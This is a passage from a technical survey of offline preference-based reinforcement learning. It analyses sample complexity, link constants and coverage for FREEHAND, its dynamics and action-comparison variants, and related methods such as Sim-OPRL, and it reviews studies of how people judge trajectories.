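Zhan and colleagues calculate the bracketing number only for linear rewards and refer readers to a statistics textbook for other classes. By standard results from approximation theory, if the reward is a function of d inputs with β bounded derivatives, log 𝒩(ε) grows like ε^(−d/β), which is N^(d/β) at precision ε = 1/N. When β ≤ d, this grows at least as fast as N, so FREEHAND's bound never shrinks as N increases.

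Coarser brackets solve this problem. Brackets of precision ε add about Nε to the slack, and the best balance is ε = N^(−β/(β+d)). The squared prediction error then shrinks at that rate, which is N^(−1/3) for β = 2 and d = 4, compared with roughly 1/N for linear rewards. The rate depends heavily on the number of inputs, and a function of a whole trajectory has H times as many inputs as a function of one step. Reward classes built from a Gaussian kernel are much smaller, with log 𝒩(ε) of order at most (log(1/ε))^(d+1).

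For neural networks, the best available analysis covers comparisons of single actions rather than trajectories. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error due to random labels by a term that grows like √(pD/N), up to logarithms and the number of actions, for a network with p parameters and D layers. The product pD therefore takes the place of log 𝒩. For a network with a million parameters and ten layers, such a bound would be informative only with more than ten million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues got good results from neural reward models with 700 comparisons, far fewer than the number of parameters in even a small network, so parameter counts cannot explain why their method worked.

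### Too rich or too small

Enlarging the class can raise C_r as well as log 𝒩, because C_r is a maximum over all candidates. With μ₁ as the reference, C_r is at most the square root of trajectory coverage. In the ten-step room, C_r² was 5 for sums of per-step rewards and 511 for arbitrary functions of the trajectory. The first class has ten unknowns (the advantage of running at each step) and the second has 1,023. Ignoring logarithms, C_r² times the number of unknowns is 50 for the first class and about 520,000 for the second.

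The small class is better only if it contains the true reward. If it does not, FREEHAND's theorem no longer applies, and more data can make the result worse. The confidence set shrinks around the candidates that best predict the logged comparisons, and these may be badly wrong about the target policy. Pessimism does not help if all the remaining candidates share the same error.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the slack is larger. Suppose some candidate's returns are all within η of the true returns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its expected log-likelihood is at most Nη²/2 below the truth's, so adding about that much to the slack keeps the candidate in the set. The rest of the proof then holds, but the bound on the loss levels off at a multiple of C_r κ η instead of falling to zero. For a return range of 5, κ is about 150, so an error of 0.01 in the returns leaves a floor of order 1.5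 C_r.

Luo and colleagues treat a true reward outside the class directly. They split the error into the part due to random labels and an approximation error, which measures how closely the best network in the class can match the truth. A larger network reduces the approximation error and increases the part due to random labels. For a true reward with smoothness β, they choose the network's size to balance the two, and the loss of the policy that picks the best-looking action shrinks like

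N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)))

Here α, between 0 and 1, describes how clearly people prefer the best action to the alternatives. With β = 2 and d = 4, the loss shrinks like N^(−1/12) when α = 0, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. As α approaches 1, the rate approaches N^(−1/4), at which halving the loss takes 16 times as many. However, the policy is not pessimistic, so the fitted reward must be accurate for every action, not only those a target policy takes.

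### The link constant

The sigmoid's slope at a return difference of x is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ). It is smallest at the largest possible difference, so for a class whose returns span a range r

κ = 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ

| Return range | Best trajectory beats worst | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

Changing the units of return does not reduce the number of comparisons needed. Dividing all returns by 10 makes the link function ten times as steep, which divides κ by 10, but it also divides ε by 10, so κ²/ε² stays the same. The range of returns measures how decisive people are about the most lopsided comparisons. It tends to grow with the length of the episode. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, ten steps give a range of 10.

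Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential dependence to the Bradley-Terry model itself rather than to their analysis. However, they prove only an upper bound, which requires a number of comparisons proportional to r² e⁴ʳ, while FREEHAND's bound requires a number proportional to κ², or about e²ʳ. At a range of 5, their factor is about 500,000 times as large, so part of their exponential dependence must come from the analysis.

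Some of the exponential growth comes from the preference model. Suppose routes A and A′ have returns of 9 and 9.5, and route B has a return of 0. The log contains equal numbers of comparisons between A and B and between A′ and B, but none between A and A′. People prefer A to B 99.988% of the time and A′ to B 99.993% of the time. Telling those two percentages apart takes well over 100,000 comparisons, whatever the algorithm. If people compared A with A′ directly, about 70 comparisons would be enough. The log covers the better route well, since half of the first trajectories follow it, which makes trajectory coverage 2. Every offline method needs an exponential number of comparisons on at least one well-covered log.

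However, this example requires a number of comparisons proportional to κ, not κ². In lopsided comparisons, the lower-reward trajectory is preferred so rarely that the labels contain little noise, and each such preference is strong evidence. FREEHAND's proof loses this advantage when it converts likelihoods into absolute differences in probability.

The loss is avoidable for the sigmoid. If the true difference in return is x and a candidate's is y, the average square root of the likelihood ratio, which the proof already uses, falls short of 1 by at least

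(x − y)² / (10κ)

For a true lead of 9 and a candidate's lead of 9.5, the actual shortfall is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per comparison. The argument through absolute differences guarantees only 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 2,500 times less. Using the shortfall directly, with slightly finer brackets, reduces the κ² in the number of comparisons to a constant times κ, without changing FREEHAND or the log. The floor for a class that does not contain the true reward also drops, from a multiple of κη to a multiple of √κ · η.

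### Attempts to reduce or avoid the exponential

The regret bound in *OPRIDE* (2026) has κ rather than κ² under the square root. Its learner starts from a log of unlabelled trajectories and chooses which pairs to show people. In one of its theorems, all the pairs come from the log, so the learner needs no new trajectories, but people must still compare the pairs it chooses.

*Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) describes a line of online work that exploits self-concordance, a limit on how quickly the slope of the link function can change. Over one unit of return difference, the sigmoid's slope changes by at most a factor of e. Once an estimate is close to the truth, the relevant slope is therefore the one at the true difference, not the smallest in the whole range. Some bounds in this work improve as the link function gets flatter near the best action. But they measure losses in the observed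 outcome, which changes little with return where the link function is flat, so this improvement does not carry over to losses in return.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm that removes the exponential dependence on the return range, R_max, by collecting new comparisons. It is designed for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on language models, where people compare two responses to a prompt. If the learner's opponent is always a weak starting model, the learner nearly always wins, and its wins give little information about how good its responses are. SE-POPO therefore replaces the opponent at intervals with the policy it has just learned. Even against a weak opponent, the learner can improve the return by a constant amount in each interval, so after about R_max intervals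 the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy. Comparisons with it are then close, and the sigmoid is steep.

The number of comparisons SE-POPO needs grows as R_max⁷. Ignoring constants, this is less than κ² only when the reward range exceeds about 6.5. The method can't be used offline because the opponents in a finished log are fixed. But a log may happen to contain a similar series of close comparisons, from poor trajectories through middling ones to good ones, and its labels are then much more informative than one would expect from κ.

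Other recent results speed up the dependence on ε instead:

- *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) needs a number of offline comparisons proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε², for an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. An exponential factor remains, and it grows as the penalty gets weaker.
- *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that offline learning needs only O(log(1/ε)) comparisons for a fixed model class. This is compatible with the 1/ε² bounds, which allow the hardest problem to change with ε. The constants depend on the class, so the result does not show that a wide return range is harmless.

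Some exponential lower bounds come from poor coverage rather than from the link function. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) discusses earlier proofs that a learner may need exponentially many samples. Those proofs use a starting policy that almost never takes the better of two actions, and a steeper link function would not improve its coverage.

### A sample-size calculation

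The table below applies FREEHAND's formula to linear rewards, with C_r = 1, δ = 0.05 and BR equal to the return range. The theorem does not specify its universal constant, so the calculation uses 1. The last column replaces κ² with κ, again with a constant of 1.

| d | Return range | ε | Comparisons with κ² | Comparisons with κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 900,000 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.9 million | 68,000 |
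| 100 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 million | 380,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 53 million | 260,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.7 trillion | 53 million |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 9.2 million | 340,000 |

Ten times as many features require about 11 times as many comparisons, and a loss one-third as large requires about 10 times as many. Widening the return range from 3 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons by almost two million if it scales with κ², and by about 1,600 if it scales with κ. Replacing log(𝒩/δ) with d + log(1/δ), as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, would reduce the number in the first row from 900,000 to about 71,000.

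## When the environment's dynamics must be learned too

So far the learner has known the dynamics, for example that running spills a full cup with probability 0.6. In most applications, the learner has to estimate such probabilities from logged trajectories. Zhan and colleagues extend FREEHAND to this case with an algorithm called FREEHAND-transition.

The algorithm builds the reward confidence set as before, and adds a confidence set for the dynamics at each step of the episode. For step h, the learner starts from a class of candidates, each of which gives the probability of every next state after every state and action. It applies the same likelihood cut-off to these candidates, using the transitions logged at step h in both trajectories of each pair. (The distribution of starting states gets its own set.) It then chooses the policy π that maximises

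the smallest value, over all r and P in the sets, of E_{π,P}[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)]

Here P consists of one candidate dynamics model for each step, and E_{π,P} is the average over the trajectories that π produces under P. Each policy is therefore judged under the reward function and dynamics that are worst for it. The choice of P affects only the first term, because the reference is a known distribution of trajectories.

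### A shortcut with two logged trips

Suppose a robot can deliver coffee by a hallway or by a shortcut through a door that is sometimes locked. Coffee is worth 3 if it arrives early, 2 if it arrives on time, and 0 if it never arrives. These values are known from thousands of comparisons of other deliveries. The hallway always gets the coffee there on time, and the log contains hundreds of hallway trips but only two attempts at the door, which was open both times. The door is actually open half the time, so the shortcut is worth 1.5 on average and the hallway is better.

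The maximum likelihood estimates are 1 for the probability that the door is open and 3 for the value of the shortcut, so a learner without pessimism takes the shortcut. It would make this mistake often, since a door that is open half the time is open on both of two attempts 25% of the time.

If the true probability were p, the probability of observing two open doors would be p². With a slack of 2, the confidence set keeps every p with 2 log p ≥ −2, or p above about 0.37. The worst-case value of the shortcut is 3 × 0.37, or about 1.1, so the pessimistic learner takes the hallway.

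More comparisons would not change this, because a preference for early coffee is not evidence about the lock. More trips through the door would, even if nobody judged them. After five open doors in five attempts, the lowest p in the set is 0.67 and the shortcut's worst-case value is just above 2. (With the slack of 9.9 that an earlier example needed for a formal guarantee, it would take 25.)

### Theorem 4 and the coverage of the dynamics

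Theorem 4 of Zhan and colleagues adds one term to the guarantee for known dynamics. It assumes that the true dynamics at each step belong to that step's class. With high probability,

V(target) − V(π̂) ≤ C_r κ √(c log(𝒩/δ) / N) + H r_max C_P √(c log(H𝒩_P/δ) / N)

The first term is the whole bound of Theorem 1. In the second, 𝒩_P is the largest bracketing number among the classes of dynamics, at precision 1/N. The H inside the logarithm is there because the true dynamics must lie in the confidence sets of all steps at once. The coverage coefficient for the dynamics is

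C_P = the largest value, over all steps h and candidates P_h, of E_target[D] / √E_data[D²]

where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities under P_h and under the truth. The numerator averages D over the states and actions that the target policy reaches at step h. The denominator averages D² over those in the log, half from μ₀ and half from μ₁.

C_P is at most the square root of step coverage, measured against this half-and-half mixture, by the same argument that limits C_r to the square root of trajectory coverage. In the coin-toss log of the ten-step room, step coverage is 2, so C_P is at most 1.4, while the limit on C_r is 32.

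Learning the dynamics also weakens the guarantee that FREEHAND never does worse than the logged behaviour. If the target is the policy that produced μ₁ and μ₁ is the reference, C_r is zero, but the dynamics term remains. Since μ₁ supplies half of the transitions, C_P is at most √2. FREEHAND-transition can therefore do worse than the logged behaviour, by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N.

### How errors at single steps add up

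The proof splits the underestimate of the target policy's value into a part due to the reward and a part due to the dynamics. To bound the second part, it replaces the candidate dynamics with the true ones, one step at a time, and adds up the changes in the policy's expected value.

When the three-step coffee robot follows the policy that always runs, a candidate model might put the chance of a spill at 0.5 instead of 0.6.

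| Dynamics | Expected value of always running |
|---|---|
| Candidate after both steps | 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.50 |
| True after step 1, candidate after step 2 | 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.20 |
| True after both steps | 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 = 3.12 |

The error after step 1 contributes 0.30 and the error after step 2 contributes 0.08. A spill on step 3 carries no penalty. The later error contributes less because the cup is still full only 40% of the time and less of the episode remains.

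The general bound on each replacement is cruder. Changing the next-state probabilities by a total of D changes the expected return by at most r_max × D, because every return is between 0 and r_max. Here D is 0.2 for a run with a full cup and r_max is 6, so the bounds are 1.2 and 0.48, while the actual changes are 0.30 and 0.08. Over H steps the bounds add up to at most H × r_max × the largest average D, which explains the factor H r_max in Theorem 4.

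This argument does not require the return to be a sum of per-step rewards. After any history up to the next state, the expected final return is between 0 and r_max, however the return depends on that history. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner therefore needs accurate next-state probabilities at the states and actions the target policy reaches, but does not have to estimate the probability of a whole trajectory directly. The same holds for a history-dependent policy, which also reaches each state and action at step h with a definite probability.

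The factor H is probably larger than necessary. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood-based confidence sets with pessimistic planning and proves an offline bound that does not depend on H for a finite class of dynamics. It assumes known rewards, returns between 0 and 1, and the same dynamics at every step. The analysis replaces the full range of returns with the variance in return that each transition causes. These variances add up to the variance of the return, which is at most 1 however long the episode is. Because the dynamics are the same at every step, longer episodes also supply more data about the same unknowns. FREEHAND-transition fits each step separately, so it doesn't gain this extra data, but the variance argument should still reduce its factor of H to about √H.

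### Two kinds of data

Theorem 4 uses one number N for everything, but its two terms draw on different information. The reward term needs labels. The dynamics term needs only states and actions, so trajectories that nobody has judged serve just as well. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* makes this explicit by giving the learner a labelled set and a separate unlabelled one. In those terms, FREEHAND-transition needs a number of unlabelled trajectories of order

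C_P² H² r_max² log(H𝒩_P/δ) / ε²

The link constant κ does not appear, because the learner sees next states directly and not through noisy comparisons. For ten-step episodes with returns between 0 and 5, H² r_max² is 2,500 and κ² is about 22,600. With returns between 0 and 10, H² r_max² is 10,000 and κ² is 485 million. If κ replaces κ², as the sharper argument for the sigmoid allows, the reward factor is 150 in the first case and 22,000 in the second. Coverage and class size can still change which term is larger, but unlabelled trajectories are usually easy to obtain, since a hospital or a factory records them anyway.

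Preferences are a poor substitute for observed transitions when learning dynamics. *RENEW* (2026) tested this in small discrete environments, using a program that labelled pairs of predictions by their distance from the true next state. Models trained only on these labels needed about a million of them to match the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The labels were more useful for correcting models already trained on transitions, where 1,600 labels reduced the errors.

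### Distances between models or likelihoods

Pessimism about dynamics was studied before it was applied to preferences. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) study logs that record a reward at every step, and they assume for simplicity that the reward function is known. Their algorithm, CPPO-TV, fits the dynamics by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate whose squared total variation distance from the fitted model is small on average over the logged states and actions. Total variation distance is half of the sum D above. The algorithm then picks the policy with the best worst-case value over the remaining candidates. Its guarantee requires only that the log cover the target policy and that the class contain the true dynamics. The target may be history-dependent, which is useful if the log covers a good policy of that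 kind but not the optimal one.

Zhan and colleagues describe their set as easier to compute because it comes directly from the likelihood. To check a candidate against the logged data, FREEHAND-transition evaluates only the probability that the candidate assigns to each next state that occurred. CPPO-TV has to compare two full distributions over next states at every logged transition, which requires an integral if the state is continuous, such as a position and a speed.

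Uehara and Sun also describe CPPO-LR, which keeps candidate transition models according to their likelihood, exactly as FREEHAND-transition does, and they prove the same guarantee for it. They note the same computational advantage and find infinite classes easier to handle this way, since the bound then needs only a bracketing number. FREEHAND-transition combines this approach with a reward that the learner knows only through comparisons.

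### Sim-OPRL: asking about simulated trajectories

A learned model of the dynamics can also generate trajectories that are not in the recorded data. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) use such a model to choose which comparisons to ask people for. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, starts from a fixed log of unlabelled trajectories and cannot act in the environment, but unlike methods limited to a fixed preference log, it can request new comparisons.

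Sim-OPRL builds likelihood-based confidence sets for the reward and the dynamics, and turns their widths into penalties. The reward penalty for a trajectory is the largest difference between the returns that any two candidates in the reward set assign to it. The dynamics penalty for a state and action is the maximum return times the largest D between any two candidates in the dynamics set. The final policy maximises expected return under the fitted reward and dynamics, minus both penalties.

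If the sets contain the truth, the penalised value is a lower bound on the policy's true value, but it can be looser than the bound found by searching directly for the worst case. With two open doors in two attempts, the dynamics set runs from 0.37 to 1, so D is 1.26 and the penalty is 3.79. The shortcut's penalised value is then −0.79, although its worst-case value is 1.10. The penalised learner would need 11 open doors in a row to prefer the shortcut, while the worst-case learner needed five.

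To choose a question, Sim-OPRL takes these steps:

1. For each reward function in the confidence set, find the policy that is best under pessimistic dynamics.
2. Among these policies, pick the two whose trajectories cause the most disagreement within the set about which one people would prefer.
3. Simulate one trajectory from each in the learned model, and ask a person to compare them.

Every policy in step 1 might be optimal, so the answers help to choose among them. Pessimism about the dynamics keeps the simulation away from places where the model is unreliable.

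The guarantee bounds the loss relative to the optimal policy by

H r_max C_T √(c log(H𝒩_T/δ) / N_o) + 2κ √(c log(𝒩/δ) / N_p)

where N_o is the number of logged transitions and N_p the number of comparisons. C_T and 𝒩_T are the counterparts of C_P and 𝒩_P for dynamics that are the same at every step. The coverage coefficient for the reward has disappeared, because the learner no longer depends on whichever comparisons the log happens to contain. When the questions use pairs from the log instead, Pace and colleagues obtain a bound that includes such a coefficient.

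One step of the proof does not hold as written, because it bounds the average width of the reward set by the error of its individual members, and different members can be wrong about different pairs. Suppose there are 100 equally common pairs and 100 candidates, each off by 0.5 in its predicted probability for a different pair. Every candidate has a root mean squared error of 0.05, yet the set is at least 0.5 wide on every pair. For linear rewards with d features, repairing the step loosens the bound by a factor of about √d. The reward coverage coefficient should still disappear from the bound.

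Extra comparisons cannot make up for a poorly learned dynamics model. If errors in the model alone cause a loss of ε_T and the tolerated loss is ε, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε = 0.2, an ε_T of 0.1 requires four times as many comparisons as a perfect model, and an ε_T of 0.19 requires 400 times as many.

In experiments, Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a scale of 0 to 100. The other offline method, OPRL, chose the logged pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. The online method, PbOP, could act in the real environment.

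| Environment | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The gap is large in the star environment because every logged trajectory there passes through a state with a negative reward. Comparisons between logged trajectories therefore provide little information about that state, whereas a simulated trajectory can avoid it. In the same environment, removing pessimism from either the final policy or the simulations lowered the returns.

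These results come from a practical approximation, in which Pace and colleagues replaced the confidence sets with ensembles of five models and set the penalty weights by hand. The true reward function supplied all the labels, and a person might find it harder to judge a simulated patient than a program does. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that the exact penalties are intractable for general classes, which motivates its algorithm that needs neither confidence set.

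The sepsis result also shows how loose the worst-case theory can be. The simulator has 1,440 states and 8 treatment combinations. For a finite environment with no further structure, Uehara and Sun's bound requires a number of transitions proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, a product of about 17 million here. The log held at most 200,000 transitions, which was apparently enough for a small neural network that shares information between similar states.

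## Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories

Zhan and colleagues also analyse feedback in which a person says which of two actions is better in a given state. The dataset then contains N comparisons for each of the H steps in an episode, or N × H in total, and each comparison consists of a state, two actions and a label.

"Better" refers to the long run. The optimal action value Q*_h(s, a) is the expected total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The judge prefers a₁ to a₀ with probability

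Φ(Q*_h(s, a₁) − Q*_h(s, a₀))

For this model, Zhan and colleagues assume that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. With a full cup, the three-step coffee robot has these values:

| Step | Q* of walking | Q* of running | People who prefer walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 | 55% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Running gives a higher immediate reward than walking at every step, so a judge who prefers walking at step 1 must be considering the rest of the episode.

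### Estimating the advantage

Like trajectory comparisons, action comparisons reveal only differences, in this case between actions in the same state. The learner therefore estimates the optimal advantage function, which measures each action against the best one available:

A*_h(s, a) = Q*_h(s, a) − the largest Q*_h(s, b) over all actions b

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Running has an advantage of −0.8 at step 1 and −0.2 at step 2, and walking has an advantage of −1 at step 3.

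The algorithm, FREEHAND-action, has two steps:

1. For each step h, find the candidate advantage function that makes the labels most probable.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest estimated advantage.

The algorithm has no confidence set or reference distribution, and it doesn't use the dynamics because the judge has in effect already done the planning. Zhu and colleagues had earlier applied maximum likelihood to such comparisons with a linear Q*, but their guarantee required the logged data to cover the entire state space, as Zhan and colleagues point out.

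### A margin in place of pessimism

Choosing the action that looks best is risky because one mistake can take the agent to a state the data does not cover, where its later choices may be arbitrarily bad. Unlike a pessimistic learner, FREEHAND-action does not avoid such states, so its proof bounds the loss from each mistake by the maximum return r_max and then shows that mistakes are rare.

They are rare only if there are few close calls, since a tiny error is enough to reverse a tiny gap. The soft-margin assumption limits close calls. For every step, every action and every α > 0, it requires

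P(0 < gap < α) ≤ (α/α₀)^β

The gap is how much worse the action is than the best one, and the probability is over the states that the optimal policy visits. A gap can be below a tenth of α₀ in at most 10% of those states with β = 1, and in at most 1% with β = 2. Setting β = ∞ gives a hard margin, where every nonzero gap is at least α₀. The coffee robot has a hard margin of 0.2.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the estimated differences have a root mean squared error of 0.02. An action can wrongly look best only if its estimated difference is off by at least 0.2. By Markov's inequality, this happens for at most 1% of the state-action pairs over which the error is averaged. The mean squared error shrinks like 1/N, and so does this bound. Under a soft margin, the same argument applies to gaps above a chosen cut-off α, and every smaller gap counts as a possible mistake.

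The assumption permits exact ties, which the proof does not handle correctly. Suppose doors A and B are equally good, and each leads to two buttons, one worth 1 and the other 0. The log covers the optimal policy that uses door A but contains no comparisons of the buttons behind door B. The learner picks B about half the time and then has to guess which button to press. All the conditions of the theorem hold, yet more data of the same kind does not help. The guarantee needs either a unique best action in each state the optimal policy visits, or a log that also covers the states reached through tied actions.

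### Which states and actions the log must cover

Let e be a candidate's error in the difference between two actions' advantages. The coverage coefficient is

C_act = the largest value, over all steps and candidates, of E_optimal[e²] / E_data[e²]

In the numerator, the state and one action come from the optimal policy, and the other action is drawn uniformly from all actions. In the denominator, the state and both actions come from the log's distribution. So the log must cover every action, including the bad ones, in the states the optimal policy visits.

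Zhan and colleagues consider this mild because whoever collects the comparisons can choose which actions to ask about, but has less control over which states occur. In the ten-step room where the logged robot tossed a coin, choosing both actions in each comparison by coin toss gives C_act = 1, while trajectory coverage is 1,024.

FREEHAND-action's guarantee applies only when the target is the optimal policy. If the logged data covers a decent policy but not the optimal one, FREEHAND can still learn a policy that performs comparably to the decent one, while FREEHAND-action has no guarantee.

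### Theorem 5

The theorem also assumes that the true advantage functions belong to the candidate classes and that advantages are bounded. With high probability, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

c H r_max |A| × (κ_A² C_act log(H𝒩_A/δ) / (α₀² N))^(β/(β+2))

Here |A| is the number of actions, 𝒩_A is the largest bracketing number among the advantage classes, and κ_A is the link constant for differences in advantage. (The printed theorem omits r_max, which appears in its proof, and includes a factor that goes to zero as β grows. That factor must be a slip, since it would make the loss vanish under a hard margin. Redoing the last step of the proof gives a factor between 1 and 2, which c absorbs here.)

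The number of comparisons per step grows like (1/ε)^((β+2)/β), which is 1/ε³ for β = 1, 1/ε² for β = 2 and 1/ε under a hard margin. Halving the loss therefore takes twice as many action comparisons under a hard margin, and four times as many with trajectory comparisons. Theorem 1 assumes no margin, so the faster rate comes from the extra assumption rather than the kind of feedback. For β below 2, the action bound has a slower rate than the trajectory bound.

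The gain in the link constant does come from the feedback. If a twenty-step episode has a return range of 20, the sigmoid gives κ ≈ 5 × 10⁸. If no single action costs more than 2 points, κ_A is about 9.5. (This requires candidates between −2 and 0, like the true advantage. The printed assumption also allows positive values up to 2, so differences could reach 4 and κ_A would be about 57.)

A rough comparison assumes two actions, a maximum return of 20, a hard margin of 0.2, coverage coefficients of 1 and a tolerated loss of 1. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, Theorem 1 then requires 2.4 × 10¹⁷ trajectory comparisons, while Theorem 5 requires 1.8 million action comparisons per step, or 36 million in total. The sharper argument for the sigmoid allows κ to replace κ² in both theorems, which reduces the totals to 490 million trajectory comparisons and 3.8 million action comparisons.

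Advantages are small when mistakes are easy to repair. As *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, a large advantage means that even the best policy would struggle to recover from the action. A robot carrying coffee may lose only two steps by taking a wrong turn, but it can't recover coffee it spills. In a twenty-step version of this task, running at the first step loses 11 points on average, which makes κ_A about 60,000.

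### Do people judge by optimal value?

Under this model, a person comparing walking with running at step 1 needs to know how often running spills the coffee and what the best policy would do next. Comparing two finished trajectories is easier because the person only has to evaluate what happened.

Judges who compare actions differently can mislead FREEHAND-action. If they count only the immediate reward, the robot learns to run at every step and averages 3.12 points instead of 4. If they look ahead but expect the robot to walk from then on, it learns to walk once and then run twice, for 3.8 points.

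The main evidence on how people judge comes from comparisons of segments, short stretches of a trajectory. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people compare segments by regret, the total advantage lost through suboptimal actions. The usual alternative, partial return, counts only the rewards within the segment. For two single actions in the same state, the regret model is the same one behind FREEHAND-action with a sigmoid link.

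Researchers taught people the rewards of a delivery game on a grid, where a van had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for coin flipping. The regret and partial return losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 54%, respectively, for the answers people actually gave. The difference is modest, but the researchers had deliberately made the best action hard to work out from most positions, which should put the regret model at a disadvantage.

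However, the game had no randomness, so regret equaled the value lost between the start and the end of the segment, and the experiment could not distinguish judging decisions from judging outcomes plus future prospects. The two differ when luck affects the outcome. Three runs without an early spill have a return of 6 and a regret of 1, while "walk, walk, run" has a return of 4 and a regret of 0. People who judge by return would prefer the three lucky runs 88% of the time, and people who judge by regret would prefer "walk, walk, run" 73% of the time.

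In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), tunnels sent the vehicle to a random exit. The researchers asked some people which path reflected better decision-making and others which path they would prefer to start with. With only ten people per group, neither wording produced a significant shift towards the model it was meant to encourage. The experiments without randomness gave clearer results. Untrained people's answers were already closer to regret than to partial return, and training people to calculate regret in one game did not bring their answers in a second game closer to it. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired them.

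People may also look ahead without assuming optimal play. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. When both groups then compared faster with more cautious driving, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more (46 people per group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result is direct evidence against a fixed Q*, because what people thought of the driver changed their answers.

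Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should sometimes allow for an agent's imperfect control over its actions. In their simulated grid with cliffs, when half the agent's actions were random, labels made assuming perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels made assuming the correct amount of randomness. Assuming the correct amount worked best at three of the four noise levels they tried.

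Other models include the person's own forecast of what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the person's estimate of the final state's value, and *SP3O* assumes that the person can foresee how the policy shown would continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it will lead and comparing it with the best alternative.

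Some judgements do not easily fit any of these models. In some comparisons in the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the lower-return segment, even though the returns were displayed, because the higher-return one looked clumsy or indirect.

Evidence against partial return doesn't count against comparing whole trajectories. Nothing happens after a complete trajectory ends, so the person comparing has no future to imagine. Without randomness, regret and return also rank any two complete trajectories from the same starting state the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories in its simulations partly for this reason, but acknowledges that they make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit.

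Even with randomness, FREEHAND could still work when people judge whole trajectories by regret. A policy's average total advantage equals its expected value minus that of the optimal policy. For example, always running has an average total advantage of −0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.88, which is 3.12 − 4. If the reward class contains the total advantage, FREEHAND can treat it as the return and still rank all policies correctly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showing that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. However, they recommend simply taking the action with the highest advantage, as FREEHAND-action does.

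### Choosing what to ask

Action comparisons suit long tasks with few actions, repairable mistakes and expert judges. A chess coach, for example, can often say which of two moves is better without seeing the rest of the game. Action comparisons can also show whether a risk is worth taking when comparisons of outcomes can't. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe action gives 0. A judge who never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble has a higher expected return than the safe action only when the prize is 11. Asking the judge which action is better shows whether to take the gamble.

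Trajectory comparisons are better when people can recognise a good result but not the decisions that lead to it. For example, a patient can say which of two completed treatments went better without knowing what the best doctor would have prescribed on the third day. Trajectory comparisons are also better when the value of an episode is not a sum of per-step rewards, and safer when the logged data covers a good policy but not the best one.

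## Must the data cover whole trajectories or only single steps?

FREEHAND's guarantee for trajectory comparisons depends on the coefficient C_r, which can be as large as the square root of trajectory coverage, so the guarantee can be weak for long episodes. Suppose the logged robot, which chose each action by coin toss, took 50 steps to cross the room instead of ten. For a policy that always runs, step coverage would still be 2, but trajectory coverage would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

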